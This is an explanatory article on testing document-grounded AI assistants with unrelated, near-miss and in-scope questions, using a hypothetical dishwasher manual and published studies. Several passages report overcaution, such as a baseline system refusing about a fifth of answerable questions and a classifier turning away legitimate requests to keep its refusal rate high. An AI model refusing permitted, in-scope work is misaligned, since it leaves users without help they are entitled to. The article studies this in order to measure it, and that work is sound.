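# Testing AI systems with questions unrelated to the text they are meant to answer from

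## What a test with unrelated questions is

Many organisations run AI assistants that should answer only from one body of text, such as a product manual or a collection of policy reports. A test with unrelated questions checks whether such an assistant keeps to its text. The evaluator asks about something unrelated to the text and examines the answer.

In a hypothetical example, a manufacturer puts an assistant on its website to answer questions about one dishwasher, and gives it the manual to answer from. An evaluator asks the assistant how many seasons the television series *Breaking Bad* had. The assistant can respond in four ways.

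The assistant can decline by telling the user that it only handles questions about the dishwasher, or redirect by also pointing the user somewhere more useful. *RCSB PDB AI Help Desk* (2026) describes a working assistant that does both for scientists who submit protein structures to the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. A quick check filters out sales pitches, job applications and spam before the system looks anything up. If the documentation doesn't cover a question, the assistant points the user to other resources or to human staff.

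The assistant can also answer correctly. *Breaking Bad* ran for five seasons, and the language model inside the assistant (a program that learned to write by processing vast amounts of text) can supply that number from its training without using the manual. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Triantafyllopoulos, Qu and colleagues, 2025) reports a pattern that fits this in an assistant that drew on expert answers about COVID-19 vaccines. The researchers gave it 150 questions on its subject and 150 messages from a real attack, which they link to the forum 4chan, on a vaccine chatbot. On a scale of one to five, human raters marked the replies to the attack messages lower for relevance (4.37 against 4.71) but almost the same for correctness (4.38 against 4.43). The two groups overlap somewhat, since the researchers had noticed that the expert answers covered some of the 4chan messages.

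Lastly, the assistant can invent an answer that seems to come from the manual. For example, if the manual has a table of eight wash programmes, the assistant might reply that the series has eight seasons, according to the table on page 14. This is the worst outcome for the user, because the page reference makes it look as if the assistant checked the answer.

A reply can mix refusing and answering. Khoeurn, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *MARO*, tested a system that answers questions using 245 Korean policy reports, and sorted its replies into clean refusals, answers and hedges, which admit that the evidence is missing but offer related or speculative information anyway. The system often hedged on questions that the reports could not answer, though there were only ten of these.

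### The questions

The dishwasher manual is the *target text*, which is the passage, document collection or job description that a system should keep to. The question about *Breaking Bad* is an *unrelated question*, which the evaluator takes from a source with no connection to the target text.

Suppose a customer asks how loud the dishwasher is, and the manual gives no figure. This is a *near-miss question*, which is on the topic of the target text but has no answer in it. *Unanswerability Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Peng, Choubey and colleagues, 2024) calls such questions "out-of-database" requests. The two kinds of question test different abilities. A system can decline the television question just by recognising that it is about a different subject, but to decline the noise question it has to notice that a text full of relevant material lacks one particular fact.

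Davis (2021), in *Unanswerable Questions about Images and Texts*, makes the same distinction for photographs, between relevant questions that a picture doesn't answer and questions unrelated to it. Someone looking at a picture of a picnic might ask what the people are eating for lunch, which some photographs would show but this one does not. They might also ask for the capital of Alaska. Davis thinks the reply to the first question should be that the picture doesn't provide the answer, and the reply to the second should be something closer to "What are you talking about?"

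Evaluators can test one system with both unrelated questions and on-topic questions that its documents cannot answer. In *Safety Evaluation of an Institutional LLM-RAG Deployment*, Dandapani, Mohan and colleagues (2026) tested an assistant that the United Nations International Computing Centre runs over World Bank documents. They asked it 200 unrelated trivia questions and 496 unanswerable on-topic questions.

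A sound test also needs *in-scope questions*, which the system should answer because the target text or the system's job covers them ("How do I clean the filter?"). Without them, an assistant that declined everything would get a perfect score. The plain system that Khoeurn and colleagues used for comparison refused the unanswerable questions, but it also refused about a fifth of the answerable ones. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) defines "operational safety" as both refusing what lies outside the assistant's job and helping with what lies inside it.

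Researchers often call tests like these adversarial, though they do not require an attacker. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) proposed "adversarial evaluation," in which the evaluator deliberately picks inputs that should expose a weakness instead of measuring average performance on ordinary examples. A customer can produce the same kind of input by accident, for example by typing a question about television into the wrong chat window.

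### The systems

The simplest system that can take this test does *reading comprehension*. It receives a passage and a question and has to find the answer in the passage, like a student doing a school reading exercise.

For a larger collection, engineers commonly use *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), in which the system fetches passages from the collection and then writes an answer from them. It usually finds the passages using *embeddings*, which are lists of numbers that represent texts. A separate model computes the embeddings so that texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. The system stores an embedding for every passage in advance. When a question arrives, the system computes the question's embedding, picks the passages with the nearest embeddings, and gives them to the language model along with the question. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and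 Fraser, 2026) lists RAG's advantages as fewer invented answers and the ability to add new facts or a company's own documents without retraining the model.

Some passage is always the closest match to a question, even when nothing in the documents is relevant to it. The question about seasons of a television series may well bring up the manual's page on programme lengths. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues warn that such weakly related passages can lead the model to write a fluent answer that nothing in the documents supports.

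A system *declines* a question when it tells the user that it cannot or should not answer it here, instead of answering it. Neither design guarantees this behaviour. Someone has to add it through training, written instructions to the model, or a *gate* that checks whether a question is in scope before it reaches the model.

### Two reasons to decline

An assistant may decline to answer because the text does not support an answer or because the operator (the organisation that runs the assistant) forbids one. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues treat these reasons as independent, which gives four cases depending on which reasons apply.

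| | Request permitted | Request forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Documents support an answer** | Answer from the documents | Refuse |
| **Documents do not support an answer** | Abstain or redirect | Abstain, and possibly flag the request |

Questions about the dishwasher can fill three of the table's four cells. A question about how to clean the filter belongs at the top left. A customer's request for instructions on opening the electrical housing belongs at the top right if the manual includes them but the manufacturer wants only technicians to have them. The question about noise belongs at the bottom left. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues propose a gate that deals only with the vertical axis, and they leave the horizontal axis to separate content filters.

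The *Breaking Bad* question's position depends on what "forbidden" means. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues use it for risky or ill-meant requests, so harmless trivia is permitted and the question belongs at the bottom left. Lei and colleagues use it for subjects that the operator's policies don't allow the assistant to discuss, so a question about television is forbidden even if it is harmless. The assistant should decline under either definition. But if an operator lets its assistant chat about anything, "five seasons" is a good answer, and a test that marked it as a failure would be applying a rule the operator hadn't set.

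Operators often make the rule for the first reason. The computing centre's specification treats out-of-scope questions as potentially unsafe because, as Dandapani and colleagues explain, an answer with no evidence behind it may be fabricated. An operator with that worry will also object to a correct answer from training knowledge, since the operator can't use the documents to tell it from a wrong one.

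A system may decline a question because it is unwilling to answer or because its documents don't contain the answer, and these reasons are easy to confuse when reading results. Peng and colleagues give the example of a Disney chatbot that someone asks how to commit a financial crime. It will probably decline, but perhaps only because its documents contain nothing on the subject. An evaluator who took this for a moral safeguard might find that the chatbot answers once its documents contain something relevant. Indira Saravanan and Fraser also distinguish unwillingness to fulfil a harmful request from inability to find the answer, and argue that inability should not count as true safety. A high refusal rate on trivia is evidence that a system stays on its subject, but very weak evidence of how it would treat a harmful request that its documents could satisfy.

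### The reverse test: unrelated text, relevant question

A similar, well-known test by Jia and Liang kept the question relevant but added a distracting sentence to the passage. In their example, the passage says that John Elway won Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38, and the question asks for the quarterback who was 38 in that game. They added a sentence about the jersey number of a quarterback called Jeff Dean in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", and a strong model of the time switched its answer from Elway to Dean. Across sixteen models, the average F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, fell from 75% to 36%.

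Those added sentences resembled the question, but unrelated text also lowers scores. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added random documents to a range of tasks. The average score of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, dropped by 9.0%, and that of a small DeepSeek model by 64.2%. Distractors that resembled the question usually did more harm. In all these experiments the system should still answer and ignore the added text, whereas it should decline to answer an unrelated question. A system that is good at finding the relevant fact among irrelevant text may therefore still fail a test with unrelated questions.

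### Where the method came from

Early reading-comprehension systems could not decline to answer. Their developers trained them on questions that always had an answer in the passage. Davis points out that a system trained this way will always output something, because answering was correct in every example it learned from. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) add in *Know What You Don't Know* that such a system only needs to pick the words that seem most related to the question and never has to check that they answer it.

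In *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension*, Levy, Seo and colleagues (2017) wanted to collect facts by having a system answer questions such as "Who is Angela Merkel married to?" from single Wikipedia sentences. Many sentences about Merkel do not mention a husband, so the system needed a way to give no answer.

The starting point was an existing model, BiDAF, which gives every word in a sentence one score for being the start of the answer and another for being the end. The model then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one across the sentence and depend only on the differences between scores. If a sentence had only two words, with scores of 1 and 0 as possible starts, the first would get a probability of 73%, and scores of 11 and 10 would give the same result. The model can therefore give its top candidate as high a probability in a sentence with no good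 answer as in a sentence with an excellent one.

Levy and colleagues added an extra position at the end of the sentence to stand for "no answer", with a score that the model learns during training. If this score is 5, the extra position gets about 98% of the probability against words that score 1 and 0, but less than 1% against words that score 11 and 10. The model calculates this probability for both the start and the end of the answer, multiplies the two, and returns nothing if the product is higher than the probability of any stretch of words in the sentence.

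To train the new output, the researchers needed questions that the accompanying sentence did not answer. They used a method from InfoboxQA, a 2016 dataset, and paired a question about one fact with a sentence about a different fact concerning the same person. For example, they paired a question about Merkel's marriage with a sentence about her being Chancellor. This gave them more than two million pairs, most of them easy. When they examined 40, only 14 (35%) contained a tempting wrong answer. In one of these, the question asked for John McCain's wife and the sentence named Sarah Palin as his running mate. The model gave the tempting answer in two of those 14 pairs and got one of the other 26 wrong, which is too few errors to prove much.

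Because the question and the sentence concern the same person, these pairs are closer to near-miss questions than to unrelated ones. Truly unrelated questions were used earlier, in research on images. According to Davis, Ray and colleagues paired photographs in 2016 with questions drawn at random from the same dataset, so most of the questions had nothing to do with the picture. Davis notes that research on images and research on text rarely cited each other. Research on text then moved away from easy mismatches when Rajpurkar and colleagues had crowdworkers write over 50,000 unanswerable questions that looked answerable.

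A question about television would have been a weak test for the text models of 2017. They could only copy words from the passage or return nothing, so they could not give a correct answer from training knowledge. A present-day language model can give such an answer, and often a good one. The question is still easy to recognise as unrelated to a dishwasher manual, but the model now has to withhold an answer it could give.

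## Where the questions come from and how they are checked

The easiest way to get unrelated questions is to take a dataset of passages with matching questions and shuffle the questions. Fu, Godbole and Jia (2023) do this in *SCENE* to make training examples. They start with *m* pairs, each made up of a question *q* and the passage *p* that answers it. They then pick a random permutation (reordering) σ of the numbers from 1 to *m* and give passage *k* question σ(*k*). If σ(*k*) ≠ *k*, the passage has another pair's question, and they label the new pair "unanswerable". If σ(*k*) = *k*, the passage has kept its own question, and they discard the pair.

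Suppose four passages are about volcanoes, Chopin, income tax and bees, in that order, and the permutation is 2, 4, 3, 1. The volcano passage gets the question about Chopin, the Chopin passage gets the one about bees, and the bee passage gets the one about volcanoes. The tax passage keeps its own question, so that pair is discarded. A random permutation leaves one item in place on average, however long the list is, so very few pairs are lost.

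The rule compares only positions in the list, not the text of the passages. Many reading-comprehension datasets include several questions about each passage. If pairs 3 and 8 share a passage, swapping their questions produces two answerable pairs labeled "unanswerable". An evaluator can prevent this by also checking that each question's old and new passages differ.

Broad questions are harder to deal with because they fit almost any text. Zanon Boito, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *NAVER LABS Europe Submission to the Instruction-following 2026 Short Track*, had this problem when they trained a system to answer questions about audiobook recordings. One question in their data was "How did the person in the text act?", which makes sense for most stories. So after shuffling, they measured the cosine similarity between the embeddings of each question and its transcript, which is 1 when two embeddings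 point in the same direction and about 0 when they have nothing in common. They kept only pairs that scored 0.1 or less, a limit they chose by looking at examples. This still left more than 100,000 mismatched pairs.

Researchers who test image models have the same difficulty and usually solve it by hand. In *Unsolvable Problem Detection*, Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024) first removed questions that suit most pictures, such as whether an object is present, since "no" is a good answer. They then shuffled the remaining questions and images and checked every pair, which left 356 questions. *CLIP-UP* (2025) describes a similar procedure in which a language model wrote the questions from image captions. The model's instructions ruled out "What is in the image?" but allowed "What animals are sleeping in the image?" The researchers then replaced each question's image with one from another question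 chosen at random and reviewed the results.

### Questions from another document

A stricter kind of shuffling never pairs a passage with a question from the same document. Saeidi, Bartolo and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretation of Natural Language Rules in Conversational Machine Reading*, used it for ShARC, a dataset about official rules on subjects such as benefits, taxes and driving. A system reads a short rule and a user's question, and replies "yes", "no" or "irrelevant", or asks the user for a missing detail. To create examples where the right answer is "irrelevant", the researchers paired a rule with a question picked at random from all those that came from other documents. One example pairs the question "Can I get Working Tax Credit?" with a rule about protective headgear for learner motorcyclists.

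Leaving out the source document removes the questions most likely to fit the text by accident, but some that fit remain. An expert checked 100 of these pairs and found 8 wrong. The researchers don't explain the errors, but ShARC includes broad questions such as "Am I eligible?", which could apply to hundreds of rules. The researchers left the training data unchanged and had experts inspect the test data and correct it where necessary.

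### Questions from a quiz

Shuffling requires a dataset with many questions and many texts, which an organisation with one assistant rarely has. Such an organisation can instead take questions from a public quiz or exam collection, as Lei and colleagues did with exam questions for *OffTopicEval*.

Dandapani and colleagues took their 200 unrelated questions from TriviaQA, a public 2017 set of trivia questions. Their assistant answers from World Bank documents, so they first removed every question containing any of about 25 terms, including "world bank", "imf", "g20" and "climate finance". A language model then sorted the 200 remaining questions by topic. The largest named groups were film and television (34 questions), geography (24), music (20) and history (20), and 32 questions fitted none of the named topics. Recording the topics is useful because one of the two systems in the audit declined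 47% of the film and television questions but only 10% of the history questions.

A keyword filter is quick to write, but it can miss questions it should remove and remove harmless ones. The list includes "ida", the abbreviation of the International Development Association, which also occurs in "Friday" and "Florida". Unless the filter matches only whole words, it will remove harmless questions containing those words. Losing them matters little when the quiz has thousands more.

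Missing a question that the documents can answer is a more serious error. The list covers institutions and development finance but not countries, cities or rivers, which World Bank reports often mention. A project report could easily contain the answer to a trivia question about the capital of an African country. Dandapani and colleagues did not have anyone check the trivia questions because, they argued, the questions inherit the properties of TriviaQA. But whether a World Bank document answers a question also depends on the document, so the only way to find out is to look at the documents. A few wrong labels could not explain the gap of about 51 percentage points between the audit's two systems, though they could matter in a closer comparison.

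### Questions written by a model

An evaluator who needs thousands of questions can have a language model write them. Zanon Boito and colleagues made a second set of mismatched questions this way because they suspected that their shuffled pairs still contained errors. They asked a small Qwen model for about 1,000 topics of conversation and kept 413. They then asked for 30 words related to each topic and 25 different questions for each word. This would have produced 309,750 questions, but they ended up with 62,040 after an automatic filter removed lines that didn't end in a question mark. The results include "Can a revoked loan be reapproved?" and "What is the role of the saw blade in determining cut quality?"

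They then paired the questions with recordings at random. Most audiobook extracts don't discuss saw blades, so most pairs should be safe, but the procedure wouldn't catch an extract that did. They were making training data, where a small share of errors is tolerable, but a test needs a further check.

Models can also write questions that are closer to the target text than the evaluator wanted. *AQUA-Bench* (Kuan and Lee, 2026) is meant to test audio models with questions that are irrelevant to a recording or about something missing from it. Its examples are what colour a barking dog is and who is playing a guitar. Both are near-miss questions, because they are about the thing in the recording. For the more varied part of the test, GPT-4o rewrote each original question to be unanswerable, which also tends to keep it on the original subject.

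Where the questions come from can change the result even when every label is right. Nesterenko, Doronicheva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?*, had a model write 40 questions that short recordings did not answer, some of them unrelated to the recording. People who had not worked on the questions verified them. Qwen2-Audio, a speech model from 2024, wrongly answered 17.5% of these questions when its instructions allowed it to say that it didn't know. It wrongly answered 78.6% of another 126 unanswerable questions, also about synthetic speech, that people had written. The researchers attribute the whole difference to where the questions came from. However, the human writers had been told to make their questions look answerable, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of who wrote the questions from the effect of how difficult they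 were.

The type of recording also affected a different system, which transcribed the speech and then answered from the transcript. It wrongly answered 11.1% of the 126 questions when a synthetic voice read the passages and 65.9% when people read them. Nesterenko and colleagues had concluded from the synthetic speech that this system was good at recognising missing information, but they had to abandon that conclusion. Evaluators who plan to use generated material should therefore also test at least a small sample of real material.

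### Messages from real users

Real messages have the spelling mistakes, missing words and odd requests that invented ones lack. Davis describes VizWiz, a collection of 31,173 photographs and spoken questions from blind people who used an app to ask about their surroundings. Some recordings start late and miss the first word or two. About 28% of the questions are unanswerable, for many reasons. Some photographs are too poor to make anything out, and some messages are not questions ("Hello, this is another try"). Someone has to sort through these to find the truly unrelated questions. Experts also had to remove pictures with private or embarrassing content before the collection could be released.

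Hostile messages are easier to find. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues, for example, used messages from an attack on a vaccine chatbot. But an assistant can decline a hostile message because it is offensive, without considering whether it is on topic.

In *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable*, Branco, Gomes and colleagues (2026) report on an assistant they built for the Portuguese government's services. They gave it 61 prompts from Do-Not-Answer, a public collection of requests that a model should refuse, such as "Tell me a dirty joke." It declined 60 of them. Six language models without the government's web pages declined between 84% and 92% of the same prompts, so most of the assistant's refusals would probably have happened whatever its job was. The assistant declined 86% of 42 milder questions outside its scope, such as requests for a codfish recipe and for football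 results.

To test whether an assistant keeps to its subject, an evaluator needs questions that it would readily answer in other settings, rather than hostile messages, which test how it treats hostile people.

### Familiar and unfamiliar questions

Most quiz questions have well-known answers that a model can recall. An evaluator can also ask about something that doesn't exist, for example who composed the opera *The Glassmakers of Velluno*. There is nothing to recall, so any name the assistant gives is an invention. The two types of question support different conclusions:

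| | Assistant declines | Assistant answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar question** | It withheld an answer that the model could have given | A correct answer comes from training knowledge, and a wrong one is an invention |
| **Question about something invented** | It kept to its text, or the model simply had nothing to recall | The answer is an invention |

A question about a familiar subject is the better test of whether an assistant stays on its subject. If the assistant declines to say who composed *The Glassmakers of Velluno*, an invented opera, it may be following its instructions, or it may just not recognize the opera, in which case it might still answer a question about *The Magic Flute*. An invented question is better for testing whether the assistant makes things up, because the evaluator doesn't need an answer key and can't mistake a lucky guess for recall.

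Obscure but real questions lie in between and are the hardest to interpret. A large model may have learned the name of a minor character in an old sitcom while a small one has not, so the same question can test recall in one system and invention in another. The evaluator can find out which it tests by asking the underlying model each question several times, without the target text or the operator's instructions. If the model answers correctly every time, the question is familiar to it. The evaluator has to repeat this check when the operator switches to a new model.

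Questions about recent events also need care. Branco and colleagues included questions about Portugal's last football match. A model can't have learned the result if the match took place after its training ended, so such a question belongs with the unfamiliar ones. The right answer changes with every match, so the question is a poor choice for a test that someone will run again next year.

### When an unrelated question has an answer

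Every method so far can produce a question that has the label "unrelated" although the target text answers it. If an assistant answers such a question from its text, it has done its job, but the test counts this as a failure. Let *c* be the share of wrongly labelled questions in the set. The refusal rate that the evaluator observes is then

observed refusal = (1 − *c*) × refusal on truly unrelated questions + *c* × refusal on answerable ones

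Suppose 10% of the questions labeled unrelated can in fact be answered from the text, and an assistant declines 95% of the unrelated questions and 5% of the answerable ones. It would decline 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 5% = 86% of the questions labeled unrelated. The assistant would appear to fail on 14% of unrelated questions when it actually fails on 5%. A perfect assistant would score 90%, because it would correctly answer the mislabeled questions.

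Wrong labels can also rank a worse assistant above a better one. Suppose another assistant declines 92% of truly unrelated questions and 50% of answerable ones. It is worse on both counts, but its observed rate is 0.9 × 92% + 0.1 × 50%, or 87.8%, which is higher than the better assistant's 86%.

An evaluator who has estimated *c* can reverse the formula. Subtracting the 0.5% from the observed 86% and dividing by 0.9 gives the original 95%. This requires knowing how often the assistant declines answerable questions, which the evaluator can estimate roughly from the in-scope questions. The estimate is rough because a stray fact in a footnote may be harder for the assistant to find than its documents' main subjects.

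A value of 10% for *c* is somewhat high but realistic. The expert who checked ShARC found 8% in a sample of only 100, so the true share could plausibly be between 4% and 15%. Davis reports 7% for a sample of the unanswerable questions that Rajpurkar and colleagues collected, although their crowdworkers wrote those questions to resemble answerable ones.

For a short text, the best check is to have someone who didn't write the questions search the text for an answer to each one, rather than just judge whether the subjects are different. This becomes impractical for a collection of thousands of documents.

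A computer can search a large collection for the known answer to each question. Fu and colleagues did something similar to find passages that resembled a question but did not answer it. They skipped every passage that contained the answer's exact words. The check is easy to run on trivia questions, which come with answers. It will miss an answer in different words ("four" for "4"). It will also raise false alarms over short answers such as "Paris", but a person can review those matches.

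Dandapani and colleagues used a more thorough search for their on-topic questions, though not for the trivia. For each question, they retrieved the ten passages in the whole collection with the nearest embeddings and asked a language model whether those passages were enough to answer it. Since one embedding model might miss the crucial passage, they repeated the search with two others from different developers and kept a question only if the passages were judged insufficient all three times. Between 87% and 89% of the 624 candidates passed each search, but only 496 (79%) passed all three. Even so, a person who labelled 30 of the remaining questions found that two were answerable.

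### A small test set, step by step

The manufacturer of the dishwasher could build a reasonable test for its assistant in a day or two. The following plan uses 100 questions.

1. **Write 40 in-scope questions.** Choose 40 short passages from all parts of the manual and write a question that each passage answers. Branco and colleagues worked in this order, from answer to question, and spread their 125 questions over all the themes of the government's website. Each question should make sense on its own and ask for one fact. Dandapani and colleagues applied these two conditions to machine-written questions, along with a third that the answer must appear in the document, and only 189 of about 1,000 passed.

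2. **Collect 40 familiar unrelated questions.** Draw about 100 at random from a quiz collection. Remove any that mention water, electricity, detergent or kitchens, and any whose answer changes over time. Put the rest to the underlying model three times without the manual, and keep 40 that it answers correctly each time.

3. **Invent 20 more.** Copy the form of the quiz questions but replace the people, books and places with made-up ones. Search the web for each name, because a surprising number of invented names belong to somebody.

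4. **Make the groups look alike.** Quiz questions tend to be long and carefully punctuated, and customers type things like "filter clean how". If only the in-scope questions look like the work of customers, an assistant could tell the groups apart by style. Rewrite some questions in each group so that all three contain both styles.

5. **Check the labels.** Give the manual and all 100 questions, in random order and without labels, to two people who did not write them. Ask them which questions the manual answers, and replace any question on which they disagree with each other or with the label.

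6. **Run the test.** Ask each question in a new conversation, so that earlier questions can't influence the answer. Record the date and the version of the model.

The check in step 5 applies to the in-scope questions too, because an assistant is right to decline a question that its text doesn't answer. Nesterenko and colleagues dropped answerable questions whose answers came after the first 30 seconds of a recording, because one of their systems could process only that much. For the dishwasher, the equivalent is making sure that the assistant has the same edition of the manual as the people who check the questions.

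Miyai and colleagues use each question as its own control. They ask it twice, once with the right image and once with the wrong one, and count a success only if the model handles both correctly. Because the wording is identical, a model can't pass by recognising a style of question. A manufacturer with several products can do the same by asking its dishwasher assistant and its oven assistant one set of questions, half about each appliance. Questions that both manuals could answer, such as how long the guarantee lasts, have to be removed first.

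The evaluator should report results for the three groups separately. Suppose the dishwasher assistant declines 38 of the 40 familiar questions and 17 of the 20 invented ones, and answers 36 of the 40 in-scope questions. Its refusal rate on familiar questions is 95%, its acceptance rate on in-scope questions is 90%, and it has made up answers to three invented questions, which are worth reading closely. With only 40 familiar questions, the true refusal rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 84% to 99%. That is precise enough to distinguish an assistant that usually declines unrelated questions from one that answers anything, but not to choose between two good ones. With 200 questions, as in the audit by Dandapani and colleagues, the range for the same 95% would be about 91% to 97%.

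## How closely the questions should resemble the text

The dishwasher test contains 60 questions that the assistant should decline, all unrelated to the manual. A crude program could pass this part of the test by ignoring common words such as "what" and "the", searching the manual for the question's other words, and declining if it found none. For "What is the capital of Mongolia?", it would search for "capital" and "Mongolia", which a dishwasher manual is unlikely to contain.

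The program gets into trouble when the questions come closer to the text:

| Question | What the manual contains | How a crude program could reject it |
|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Mongolia? | Nothing on the subject | The question and the manual share no important words |
| Who designed the spray arm? | A page on the spray arm, but no people's names | The question asks for a person, and the manual names nobody |
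| How much water does the quick programme use? | A water figure for the eco programme only | It couldn't, because the words match and there is a figure of the right kind |

The questions about the spray arm and the quick programme are both near-miss questions. The quick programme question is harder because the manual contains a plausible wrong answer, the figure for the eco programme. To decline to answer, a system has to distinguish between the two programmes.

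Questions that closely resemble the text take more work to check for whether the text answers them. A dishwasher manual obviously won't include the capital of Mongolia, but someone has to read every table and footnote to be sure that it doesn't give the quick programme's water use.

### Relevance and plausible wrong answers

Rajpurkar and colleagues set two requirements for the unanswerable questions in their 2018 dataset, SQuAD 2.0. Each question had to be relevant to its paragraph, so that a system couldn't reject it by comparing words. The paragraph also had to contain something of the type asked for. For the question "Which company was founded in 1992?", for example, the paragraph had to mention a company.

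One paragraph in the dataset, about American conservation law, mentions a 1937 treaty on whale hunting without naming it, and then the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. A crowdworker asked for the treaty's name and gave the Bald Eagle Protection Act as the plausible wrong answer. When systems wrongly answered unanswerable questions like this one, about half of their answers exactly matched the crowdworker's plausible wrong answer, and the same was true of people.

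The researchers then compared their questions with two kinds that a computer can produce. For one kind, a program paired existing questions with other paragraphs from the same article that shared distinctive words with them. For the other, it edited answerable questions by rule, replacing names and numbers with similar ones and some words with their opposites. The researchers trained and tested three systems on each kind, mixed about equally with answerable questions. These are the best scores:

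| Unanswerable questions | Best F1 score |
|---|---|
| Matched with another paragraph by a program | 83.0 |
| Edited by rule | 89.6 |
| Written by people | 67.6 |

The F1 scores are averages over answerable and unanswerable questions. On an unanswerable question, a system gets full marks for declining and none for answering. A system that declined every question would score about 50, and people scored 89.0 on the human-written set. The systems date from 2018 and current models are far stronger, so only the order of the scores is still of interest.

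Questions closer to the text were not always harder. The rule-edited questions were the easiest, even though they keep nearly all the words of a question that the paragraph does answer and so are closer to the text than the matched ones. Rajpurkar and colleagues point out that the rules produced little variety. A system that trains on thousands of such edits can probably learn to spot them. The human-written questions were unanswerable for many different reasons. In a sample of 100, 21 changed a name, number or date, 20 used an opposite, 9 added or removed a negation, and 24 asked for something that the paragraph didn't say.

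### Training at one distance and testing at another

Each of those systems was trained and tested on the same kind of question. Fu and colleagues studied what happens when the training and test questions differ. They trained RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, on SQuAD's answerable questions plus one or two kinds of unanswerable question. They then tested it on a part of SQuAD 2.0 with 5,945 unanswerable questions.

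| Unanswerable questions in training | Unanswerable test questions declined | F1 on answerable test questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 91.5 |
| Shuffled | 3.4% | 91.3 |
| Paired with look-alike passages | 43.1% | 85.5 |
| Look-alike passages plus machine-edited questions | 62.2% | 81.4 |
| Written by people (SQuAD 2.0's own) | 81.8% | 84.6 |

The look-alike passages shared as many words as possible with the question but did not contain its answer. The researchers devised the machine-edited questions themselves. A program blanked out an average of just under 30% of a question's words, and a second language model filled the gaps. In one case this turned a question about the home state of Chris Daughtry, a contestant on *American Idol*, into one about Daughtry and Audrina Patridge, whom the passage doesn't mention. RoBERTa then tried to answer the new question, and its response, which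 could be "no answer", became the label. The program threw out cases where this label looked doubtful.

The model trained on shuffled questions was given many examples of when to decline, but it declined only 3.4% of the near-miss questions, where the subject matched and a single fact was missing. A high refusal rate on unrelated questions is therefore poor evidence that a system will notice a missing fact. This experiment can't show how far the two refusal rates would differ for a present-day assistant, because RoBERTa learned to decline only from these examples, whereas developers train current models to decline in many other situations.

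Training on shuffled questions worked much better for a different test, BoolQ-3L, which consists of yes-or-no questions. A search program made its unanswerable questions by pairing questions with similar passages that don't answer them, rather than people trying to write questions that looked answerable. After training on shuffled pairs, RoBERTa declined to answer 78.4% of these, compared with 88.4% after training on the dataset's own unanswerable questions.

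A third dataset, ACE-whQA, isolates the effect of a plausible wrong answer. It has 250 "competitive" unanswerable questions, whose passages contain something of the type the question asks for, and 245 "non-competitive" ones, whose passages don't. In the dishwasher example, the quick programme question would be competitive and the spray arm question non-competitive.

| Unanswerable questions in training | Competitive questions declined | Non-competitive questions declined |
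|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | 46.3% | 76.3% |
| Paired with look-alike passages | 68.1% | 86.9% |
| Written by people (SQuAD 2.0's own) | 31.7% | 60.2% |

The model's rate of declining questions was 19 to 30 percentage points lower when the passage contained a plausible wrong answer, regardless of how the model was trained. An evaluator who leaves out such questions will make the model look better than it is.

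The bottom row is surprising, because the human-written questions that were the best training for SQuAD 2.0 were the worst for ACE-whQA. The model's F1 score on answerable questions was about the same as after shuffled training (78.6 against 78.0), so it didn't make up for the poor result there. It seems to have learned the particular ways SQuAD's crowdworkers made questions unanswerable. The results also varied considerably between the three training runs, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Still, they are a reason not to assume that a system that handles close questions will also handle more distant ones.

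### Near and far requests to an assistant

Researchers who build *intent classifiers* have studied the same problem. These systems sort a user's request into one of a fixed list of tasks, such as paying a bill or changing a PIN, and should reject requests that fit none of them.

Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues (2021), in *Are Pre-trained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?*, tested intent classifiers on out-of-scope requests both near to and far from the tasks the classifiers supported. They started with 15 banking tasks from CLINC150, a public dataset of requests to a virtual assistant. They removed five tasks that resembled the others, such as asking when a bill is due, and used requests for those five as the near ones. This is an easy way to get near-miss questions with fairly safe labels, because the researchers decide what the system supports. For the far requests, they used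 CLINC150's own out-of-scope examples, which are mostly about other subjects.

The classifier computes a probability for each of the ten remaining tasks and rejects the request if the highest probability is below a threshold. With five training examples per task, RoBERTa rejected 97.0% of far requests but only 78.4% of near ones. It sorted 83.8% of in-scope requests correctly in both cases.

Refusal rates at different distances are only comparable if the acceptance rates are similar too. Another model in the study, ELECTRA, seems to contradict this pattern because it rejected 89.4% of near requests and 87.3% of far ones. But the researchers chose the threshold separately for each test, and ELECTRA kept up its refusal rate in the near test by turning away more legitimate requests. It handled only 64.8% of in-scope requests correctly in that test, against 75.5% in the far one.

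Shared words don't fully explain the errors. When the researchers blanked out the words that confusable tasks had in common, RoBERTa still made most of the same mistakes. In a request about when a water bill was due, the blanks left little more than "what day" and "my water", yet the model was 84% confident that the user wanted to know a bill's balance.

Training on out-of-scope requests that resemble in-scope ones may help more than training on distant ones. Li, Larson and Leach (2024), in *Generating Hard-Negative Out-of-Scope Data with ChatGPT for Intent Classification*, had ChatGPT write requests of this kind. Classifiers missed more of them than of ordinary out-of-scope requests, and adding them to the training data improved detection of both kinds. By contrast, training on shuffled questions, which are distant from the text, barely helped with the close questions in SQuAD 2.0.

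Large language models are fairly good at recognizing out-of-scope requests without special training data. In *Agentic Clustering* (2026), a language model sorted CLINC150's requests and could put them in an "out of scope" category. It put 891 of the 1,000 out-of-scope requests there, along with 96 of the 4,500 in-scope ones.

The same paper describes many of those 1,000 requests as close to something the assistant does. But when Zhang and colleagues checked 100 of CLINC150's out-of-scope examples, they found only four related to banking and none about credit cards. Both descriptions can be right, because the full dataset covers 150 tasks, from banking to travel and small talk, and Zhang and colleagues used only a small part of it. For example, a request about a delayed train is close to what a travel agent's assistant handles, even though it is far from anything a bank's assistant does. Evaluators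 who borrow "hard" questions therefore have to check that the questions are hard for the system they are testing.

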